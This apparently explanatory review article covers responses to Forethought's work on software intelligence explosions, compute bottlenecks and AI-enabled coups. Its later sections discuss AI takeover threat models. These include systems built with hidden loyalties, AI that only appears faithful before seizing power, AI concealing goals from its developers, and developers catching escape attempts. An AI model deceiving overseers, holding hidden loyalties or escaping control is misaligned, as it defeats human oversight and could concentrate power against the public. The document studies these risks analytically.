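# Reception and criticism of Forethought's research on the intelligence explosion and concentration of power

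## What Forethought has argued and who has responded

Forethought is a research non-profit in Oxford, England, that studies how society might handle AI systems far more capable than people. Since March 2025, its researchers have argued that AI could sharply speed up its own development without new hardware, that a handful of people could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, and that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much as ensuring survival. Economists, AI safety researchers, philosophers and readers of online forums have responded, mostly in working papers and forum threads.

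Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024. When they announced it the following March, they described its field as "AI macrostrategy", meaning the largest strategic questions that advanced AI raises, rather than the design of any one system or law. MacAskill is the best known of the founders. He was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, and Forethought's profile of him lists him as a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, two institutions of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Davidson came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, where he was on a team that wrote long reports on when advanced AI might arrive. The other main authors are Fin Moorhouse, Rose Hadshar, Lukas Finnveden and Daniel Eth.

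Forethought is sometimes confused with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill had founded earlier. The foundation ran from 2018 to 2024, according to the EA Forum's entry *Forethought Foundation*. Forethought used what remained of it to start its operations, but is a separate project with a different subject.

Two wealthy donors, whom the launch announcement did not name, paid for Forethought's early work. Its *About us* page now lists fourteen staff and credits donations from private individuals. The founders said at the start that they would write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and publish mainly on their own website and as preprints. Much of the criticism therefore appears in the same informal places as the work. The founders also said they would have no party line, so an objection to one author's paper does not necessarily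 apply to another's.

### The four works

Forethought's research centres on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid and sustained rise in AI capabilities that happens because AI systems do the AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in 1951 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1966. Forethought added an attempt to estimate how likely such an event is and a long list of things that could go wrong in it.

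In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the paper that launched Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the total cognitive work AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, because developers were using more hardware, getting more out of each unit of it and improving models after their initial training. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, its growth rate would largely determine how fast the combined total grows, but institutions would not speed up to match. They illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy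 would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions that would arrive in quick succession. One is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers and users did not intend, seize power from humanity. Others include new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and takeover by the people who control the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges will come before any trustworthy superintelligence exists to help, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. They therefore reject what they call an "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything or succeeds and lets the AI sort out the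 rest.

The second paper, also from March 2025, is narrower and more technical. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) address the common objection that chips are slow to design and factories slow to build by asking what would happen if the stock of compute never grew. Compute is the hardware, and the calculations done on it, that developers use to train and run AI models and test research ideas. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a fixed stock of compute. Eth and Davidson conclude that one could well happen. They argue that soon after AI systems can do the whole job of AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that the historical record suggests the resulting improvements would more than offset the growing difficulty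 of finding new ones. They expect limits on experiments and the months-long training of new models to slow the process, but think developers could plausibly work around both.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a person or small group could seize power through control of advanced AI. Would-be rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. An AI workforce removes that check, and the authors see three ways this could lead to a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could have systems built with hidden loyalties, which they would pass on to successor systems until some of these ran military equipment. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, persuasion or hacking to themselves. These scenarios assume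 AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, but they don't require it to be misaligned. A system that faithfully follows instructions can serve one person's coup, and one that only appears faithful might also help until it takes power for itself. The authors think that countermeasures begun early could make the risk very low. They propose audits for hidden loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and wide sharing of access to the best systems.

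The last of the four, Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), is a series of five essays and a supplement. MacAskill published it in August, and Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays. It belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most longtermists have concentrated on preventing extinction and other catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers: the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century ("Surviving") and how good the future is if people avoid that, as a share of the best one feasible ("Flourishing"). If the first is 80% and the second 10%, roughly as he supposes, removing all the risk to survival adds 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% of 10%). Raising Flourishing to its maximum adds 72%,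 or 36 times as much. Because Flourishing may be much harder to influence, he puts the two "in the same ballpark" of priority.

### What r measures

In Eth and Davidson's model, whether a software intelligence explosion could happen depends on a single quantity, r, which economists call the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient when the same result takes half the compute.

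If AI systems do all the research and compute is fixed, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. One doubling of effort produces, by definition, r doublings of software efficiency. Those supply r further doublings of effort, which produce r × r doublings of efficiency, and the next round produces r × r × r.

| Doublings of software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
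|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Round 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 1.69 |
| Round 3 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Round 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 2.86 |
| Round 5 | 0.17 | 1 | 3.71 |
| Total after five rounds | 1.94 | 5 | 11.76 |
| Resulting gain in efficiency | about 4 times | 32 times | about 3,500 times |

At r = 0.7, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before it. The rounds that follow the first push add up to at most 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 2.3 doublings, which leaves software about five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. At exactly 1, the rounds stay the same size. At r = 1.3, each round is larger than the one before it, and the total has no limit.

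A little algebra gives the same threshold and shows how the pace of progress changes over time. If C is cumulative research effort and A is software efficiency, the definition of r makes A proportional to C^r. The number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so C increases at a speed proportional to C^r. Dividing that speed by C gives its growth rate, which is proportional to C^(r − 1). As research accumulates, this rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Progress below the threshold therefore continues, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If the first doubling after full automation took 12 months, the fifth would take about 39 months at r = 0.7 and a little over 6 months at r = 1.3.

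Chan and colleagues use a more general version in which r equals λ ÷ β. λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, given that some will duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot, for example by treating a more capable AI system as simply more researchers. Taken literally, the model also implies infinite progress in a finite time whenever r stays above 1, which cannot happen because r must drop below 1 as software nears its physical limits. Economists disagree about the value of r today, and about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would break the loop regardless of r.

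### The respondents

Growth economists, who study how research turns into technological progress, have engaged most closely with the software argument, since Eth and Davidson borrowed their tools to make it. They publish mainly in preprints, such as Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and through Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI trends and published Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Few of these papers have the standing of a journal article, but their models and data are open enough for others to check. Davidson has also worked with economists, publishing a paper on automated AI research in July 2026 with three co-authors, including the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia.

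A second group consists of AI safety researchers who regard AI takeover as the overriding danger and want attention to stay on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse had such people in mind when they attacked the "all or nothing" view, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk, as a proponent. This group writes largely on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, where Forethought also posts its work. Forethought's *Donate* page carries praise from several prominent safety researchers: Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Forethought chose those testimonials to raise money, and they are better evidence of respect for Forethought than of agreement with any particular claim.

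Some philosophers doubt that there will be a singularity in the mathematical sense, with growth becoming infinite at a definite date. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, examined that possibility in his preprint *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Forethought lists the preprint, one of the more sceptical treatments of the subject, on its own *Our research* page.

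The remaining critics are readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, many of them anonymous or writing under first names. They raise points that formal papers pass over. Under the launch announcement, one reader asked Forethought why it would not name its two donors, given the conflicts of interest common in AI. Another complained that the method in a later forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, was needlessly complicated, and the author asked which parts. Nobody reviews these comments before they appear, so they should be judged on their reasoning alone. But Forethought's authors read and answer them, which makes the threads the best record of how the group defends its work. The Better Futures essays received particularly full discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, which devoted a week to them in April 2026, with Moorhouse taking questions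 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

By September 2026 the software argument had spread well beyond these circles. A paper by Chan and 21 colleagues builds on Eth and Davidson's report, cites the work on coups, and urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is a sign of how far their ideas have spread but not an independent assessment of them.

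## The dispute over AI progress without more hardware

Eth and Davidson's case for a software intelligence explosion depends on two premises. The first is that research improves software fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This requires r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, to be above 1. The second is that automated researchers can keep making progress with a fixed amount of compute. Critics have disputed both premises, mostly with the same economic models that Forethought uses, and their case against the second is stronger.

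### Are the returns high enough?

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers in those areas has grown. If efficiency doubles every year while the research workforce doubles every two years, r is 2. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists it alongside other published estimates, including Davidson and Houlden's from the later Forethought forecast *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's from a 2024 survey of methods, *Estimating idea production*.

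| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates are all above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the range is 0.38 to 2.71.

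Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the inputs at one company, OpenAI. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Those figures put r just under 1. They leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher. Chan and colleagues point to an error that would make the estimates too high. All the data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some software improvements, including the transformer architecture behind modern language models, help mainly at large scale. With compute fixed, researchers might not have made those gains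 at all.

Ho and Whitfill's most damaging calculation holds compute fixed while the number of researchers grows. They used economists' standard Cobb–Douglas formula, with research effort equal to compute to the power of 2/3 multiplied by labour to the power of 1/3. The 2/3 is their guess at compute's share of research spending, which in a competitive market should match how much compute contributes. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, and the effective r falls to a third of its original value. Their central estimates drop to between about 0.4 and 0.6. For r to stay above 1, it would have to start above 3, and only the upper ends of the widest ranges in the table are that high.

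More than two years before Forethought's first papers, the philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputed the claim that self-improving AI will get smarter at an accelerating rate until it exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He thinks a claim that large deserves very little credence until its defenders supply many excellent reasons for it. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. For example, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks handing the research to machines wouldn't help much, because they would run out of easy discoveries too.

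But r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and one of Thorstad's own examples shows that r can still be high when research productivity falls sharply. Engineers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold. The industry had to raise its research effort about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, to get about 21 doublings of capacity, which gives an r of about 5. (This counts spending on equipment as well as people, so it isn't directly comparable with the software estimates.) No explosion followed, because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them. Falling research productivity alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. It also matters how fast productivity falls and how much of the research machines can do.

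Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answered the philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. This answers Thorstad's point about the burden of proof well, but partly by claiming less. They also defend the strong version with data from machine learning and a new mathematical model, but this argument depends on the same uncertain measurements.

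### Does compute limit progress?

Davidson has called compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and he answers it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. Sceptics argue that nobody can tell which machine learning ideas work without trying them, which takes compute, so even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

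Economists put this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Davidson works with a related number, ρ, which is 0 when the elasticity is 1 and negative when the elasticity is lower. If K is compute, L is research labour and the two have equal weight, then

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

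If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, and the speed can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of 2^2.5, or about 6 times today's speed. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times. The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson had heard of run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times today's speed.

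| Research labour, with compute fixed | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson gives many reasons to think ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. One of the strongest is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that researchers have been able to run fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training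 runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms have kept improving. That is good evidence against a severe bottleneck, though research staff also grew quickly in those years, which may have hidden a mild one.

Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers starting work tomorrow would speed up progress only sixfold, since they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every piece of code. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. These estimates are his judgement about a situation nobody has observed, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

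Davidson put the overall chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined one as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware. This definition is demanding, because a 100,000-fold gain is more than ten years of progress if software efficiency normally triples each year. A ceiling of 6 times today's speed of progress would rule out such an explosion, while a ceiling of 32 times would leave room for it. A 1,000-fold gain in a year would be alarming but would not count. Davidson was unsure whether he and Epoch AI disagreed about the final answer.

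However, showing that ρ is near zero isn't enough to support Davidson's case for an explosion unless r is also well above 1. He treats ρ = 0 as the case without a hard bottleneck, says that he and Eth assumed it in their report, and thinks returns are then "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. But ρ = 0 gives the Cobb–Douglas formula, which Ho and Whitfill used to cut r by a factor of three. Under that formula, progress has no maximum speed, but each extra researcher still adds less than the one before, so the feedback loop can die out. Davidson's equal weights would halve r, so it would have to start above 2 for an explosion to occur.

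Whitfill and Wu tried to replace these guesses with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Using 27 firm-years of figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they examined how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should shift heavily towards compute when its price falls. Their basic model found such a shift, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that compute would not be an obstacle.

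They then changed only how they measured compute, counting how many experiments near the size of its largest training runs a company could run with its research compute. The elasticity came out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on the compute side. That suggests compute can replace researchers when it is measured in raw units, which were getting cheaper, but that companies couldn't do without it when it is measured in near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive.

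Davidson's reply that experiments will need less compute also fails under the near-frontier model. Better algorithms make each experiment more efficient, but they also make the training run it has to match more efficient, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. It would help if researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large systems. They already extrapolate this way to some extent, and nobody knows how much better automated researchers would be at it.

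Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the low estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Josh You of Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little reason to think it did. The study's main value is in showing that the dispute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

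### The 2026 models

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for economists to look for the feedback loop directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much more research is done for each point AI models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. (The co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, whose earlier findings the paper calls inconclusive.) From past models they estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. They take r to be 1, so progress sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

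The actual figure appears to be about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was probably too high, and a twofold gain would lower the figure to about 4%. They also think that recent models add more per point than earlier ones did, so an average over the whole period understates the current value.

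The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, but one of the estimates the paper lists has it growing tenfold. If that estimate is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The paper's conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain itself is reasonable, but it depends on which published growth rate is right.

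Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, gets an even more finely balanced result. He objects to models in which enough mediocre researchers can always replace one brilliant one, and he separates two kinds of progress: AI becoming able to do more research tasks, and AI doing those tasks with less compute. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. For the range of tasks, he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. His baseline estimates are a return of 3.45 on the range of tasks and 1.07, just above 1, on efficiency.

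He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The share depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the objection that worried Davidson most. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, which might make an explosion more likely.

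Chan and colleagues say that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. They calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which average about 1.4, without reducing them to account for fixed compute. With that reduction, r would be about 0.5 and progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues say that they ignore compute limits for simplicity, call the evidence on those limits mixed, and accept that an explosion could not happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Their paper, which Eth and Davidson co-wrote, adds no new measurement of r or of the compute bottleneck.

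METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Compute is also still growing, so the doubling does not show that progress would keep accelerating without new hardware.

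### What survives if r is below 1

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years does not depend on the feedback loop. They count growth from every source, including the new hardware that the software argument excludes. Their claim does require AI that can replace human researchers and enough chips to run very many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has the compute for the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's. If r were below 1, that workforce would not set off runaway progress in software, but it would still add enormously to the world's research effort, and it would grow whenever companies bought more chips.

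A reader on LessWrong objected that the claim relied on a trend METR had not yet published. The objection was fair at the time, but METR has since published its measurements of the tasks AI can complete, and the trend has sped up.

Bottlenecks outside AI research are a more lasting difficulty. New drugs need trials and new materials need supply chains, and Chan and colleagues accept that such constraints might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technological progress much. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could be very uneven, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

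## Whether coups and other challenges distract from misalignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start preparing now for a wide range of grand challenges, including AI takeover. Critics who expect misaligned AI to seize power reply that most of the other challenges will never arise, and that work on them draws people away from the one problem on which everything else depends. Forethought's work on coups is easier to defend against this criticism than its broader agenda, because most measures that would prevent a coup would also make an AI takeover harder.

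### The case against waiting

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the grand challenges under ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, ways of concentrating power, ways of locking in values, AI agents and digital minds, the governance of space, new competitive pressures, damage to collective reasoning, abundance, and challenges not yet foreseen. Some of these are remote from today's politics. They point out that giving every AI system a vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. And the first country or company to exploit the resources of the solar system could dominate all the others without fighting.

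MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some of these challenges to an aligned superintelligence, but not all of them. For example, an agreement to share power has to come early, because countries might sign it while none knows which will lead in AI, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to sign. Slow-moving institutions need a head start, and early decisions set precedents. What people do now can also affect how soon superintelligent advice becomes available, how good it is and who can use it.

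One reader doubted that waiting would do much harm, in a comment on *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a favourable summary of the paper by a blogger who hoped to work at Forethought. The reader argued that if AI makes progress ten times faster, people could do ten years of work on space governance in one year once that AI arrives. If they couldn't trust AI to help, that would be a failure of capability or alignment, and they should work on fixing that instead. The reader made an exception for the moral status of digital minds, since people could be mistreating them during the delay.

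This is a good objection to early research on questions that AI could later answer, but a weaker one to early negotiation. Human institutions would not speed up along with technology, so a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate today would not take one year then. A country with a head start in space would also have less reason to negotiate. But this defence covers only the opportunities that will close, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have to argue that separately for each challenge.

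### If takeover is the likely outcome

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that anyone who is "a single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake. Greg Colbourn disagreed a week after they posted *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that nobody has shown, even in principle, that people can align or control a superintelligence. He estimated about a 90% chance of takeover if anyone builds one, and attributed most of the remaining 10% to exotic factors beyond human control. Most of the other grand challenges arise only if humans stay in charge, so he thought few of them would ever arise. He also criticized the paper for never mentioning a pause or moratorium, which he considers the only practical solution.

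The complaint about a pause is only partly fair. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not call for a halt, but Colbourn himself quotes passages in which they discuss slowing the intelligence explosion, for example through mandatory safety tests before release. They also raise the possibility of starting the explosion earlier so that it unfolds more gradually, which runs directly against his suggestion. Colbourn called this reckless because nobody knows at what point AI would begin to improve itself.

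MacAskill and Moorhouse had also written that there are reasonable arguments for expecting takeover as the "default" outcome without concerted efforts to prevent it. Colbourn treated this as a concession and asked what people who put the risk at only 10% think will happen in the other 90% of cases. Moorhouse replied that a default is what happens without countermeasures, so the term doesn't settle how likely takeover is overall. He added that being unable to describe an alternative future is poor evidence for takeover. In the 1970s, some forecasters predicted that the world would run out of basic materials by 2000, and their opponents couldn't name the technologies that would prevent it. Colbourn answered that those opponents at least had sound theoretical arguments, and that nobody has one showing that superintelligence can be aligned. He may be right, but the lack of a proof that alignment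 is possible is not enough to justify putting the risk of takeover at 90%.

In a side discussion in the same thread, Colbourn claimed that safe superintelligence would need at least thirteen nines of reliability, or less than one failure in ten trillion. Another commenter, Sharmake, thought one or two nines might be enough. Sharmake argued that an AI system would get far fewer real chances to escape, probably hundreds or thousands, and that developers who caught it trying could respond. The second reason matters much more than the first. If developers caught 99% of attempts but changed nothing, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a successful one. If they fixed the problem after the first attempt they caught, the risk would be closer to 1%. Sharmake's case therefore depends on how well developers would respond to a warning, and Colbourn objected that it assumes they could align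 such a system at all.

### How to divide the effort

Moorhouse also compared an optimist who puts the chance of takeover at 1% with a pessimist who puts it at 60%, assuming that work on takeover and work on other challenges are equally tractable and neglected. Takeover work is 60 times as important to the pessimist as to the optimist. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, which the pessimist thinks has a 40% chance and the optimist a 99% chance, so it is about 0.4 times as important to the pessimist (40/99). Moorhouse suggested that the disagreement might be less sharp than it seems.

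The figures are right, but they understate the gap. Someone dividing a budget needs to compare the two kinds of work with each other, and the ratio between them moves from 1:99 to 60:40, an almost 150-fold change.

| Chance of AI takeover | Value of takeover work compared with other work, if equally tractable |
|---|---|
| 1% (Moorhouse's optimist) | 1 to 99 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 60% (Moorhouse's pessimist) | 1.5 to 1 |
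| 90% (Colbourn) | 9 to 1 |

Assuming equal tractability means assuming that the effort needed to remove 1% of the takeover risk would also make a future without takeover 1% better. There is no particular reason to expect this, and tractability probably depends on the risk itself. Many people consider takeover very likely because alignment looks very hard, in which case extra alignment research would achieve less. If other work were ten times as tractable, it would be slightly more valuable even at Colbourn's 90%, so a high estimate of the risk is not enough to settle how to spend the money. At a 10% risk, takeover work would be as valuable as other work if it were nine times as tractable, which is possible if a few cheap precautions would remove most of the danger.

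Colbourn avoids part of this difficulty because he wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, rather than recommending alignment research. He argued that a halt would make the other work redundant. Moorhouse replied, "Makes sense." He had disputed Colbourn's estimate of the risk throughout, so he was probably agreeing only that the conclusion follows if halting development is the only way to avoid takeover.

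A successful moratorium would make much of the other work less urgent, but not redundant. Colbourn's moratorium would last until people could build superintelligence safely or the world agreed to accept the remaining risk, and he acknowledged that the other challenges would become relevant then. A ban on superintelligence would also leave less capable systems in use, some of which could help people design weapons or concentrate power.

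### Coups as a parallel to AI takeover

Forethought announced its coup report on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. It called the risk of AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. In both scenarios, it said, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking, and it seizes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for that group.

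The claim that coups are comparable in importance to misalignment depends on how long a coup's effects would last. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country leading AI development could end in control of the whole world. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* goes further, arguing that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, since current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Forethought admits that later training for economic output could make AI less nice. A bigger problem is that the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about an AI system that has seized power, because that system is not typical and has already done something its developers tried to prevent.

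Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned Davidson about the report in *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Davidson said he ranks coups second to AI takeover in importance but thinks extra effort is better spent on coups, because so few people work on them. He said many researchers look for bad goals that AI picks up by accident, while very few study loyalties that somebody has hidden on purpose. That was a reasonable description in 2025, but by September 2026 Chan and colleagues had listed the erosion of checks on power as one of the three main risks of an intelligence explosion.

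Filan pointed out that alignment researchers are trying to get AI to do what a person wants, so their success might make coups possible. Davidson repeated the report's point that AI that only appears loyal could still carry out a coup. He conceded that a leader who knew the AI was misaligned would hesitate to rely on it. If everyone knew that alignment was unsolved, solving it would therefore increase the risk of coups.

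Filan then asked whether fear of misalignment might hold back the heads of AI companies. He reasoned that a company able to give an AI system a hidden loyalty would know that such systems can conceal their goals, and should worry that this one was hiding something from the company too. Davidson answered that a system capable of deception might not be inclined to deceive, and that the company might have good tests for this. Filan thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a hostile AI should deter people who already live comfortably. He added that plotters would need to spread their AI through the military faster than usual. Davidson said he hadn't thought of this and that it offered some hope. But he said it would help only if companies were worried enough about misalignment to be cautious, and he doubts they will be.

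Filan's argument gives researchers worried about coups a reason to want good evidence of misalignment, because it would deter plotters as well as careless developers.

### How likely coups are

Davidson distinguishes coups by military officers, by heads of state and by AI companies. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Elected leaders have more often dismantled the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela, and Davidson thinks AI would make this considerably easier. He is most worried about autocracies such as China and Russia, where he says the leader is already at least halfway to unchecked power.

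Davidson considers company coups more speculative than coups by a head of state. An AI company would have the best access to its own systems, whereas a head of state would have to demand it. But a president could openly claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, while a company would have to hide its systems' loyalties, perhaps for years, from auditors and from a military that already looks for foreign interference. Davidson thinks keeping that secret may prove impossible. He does not say which kind of coup is more likely.

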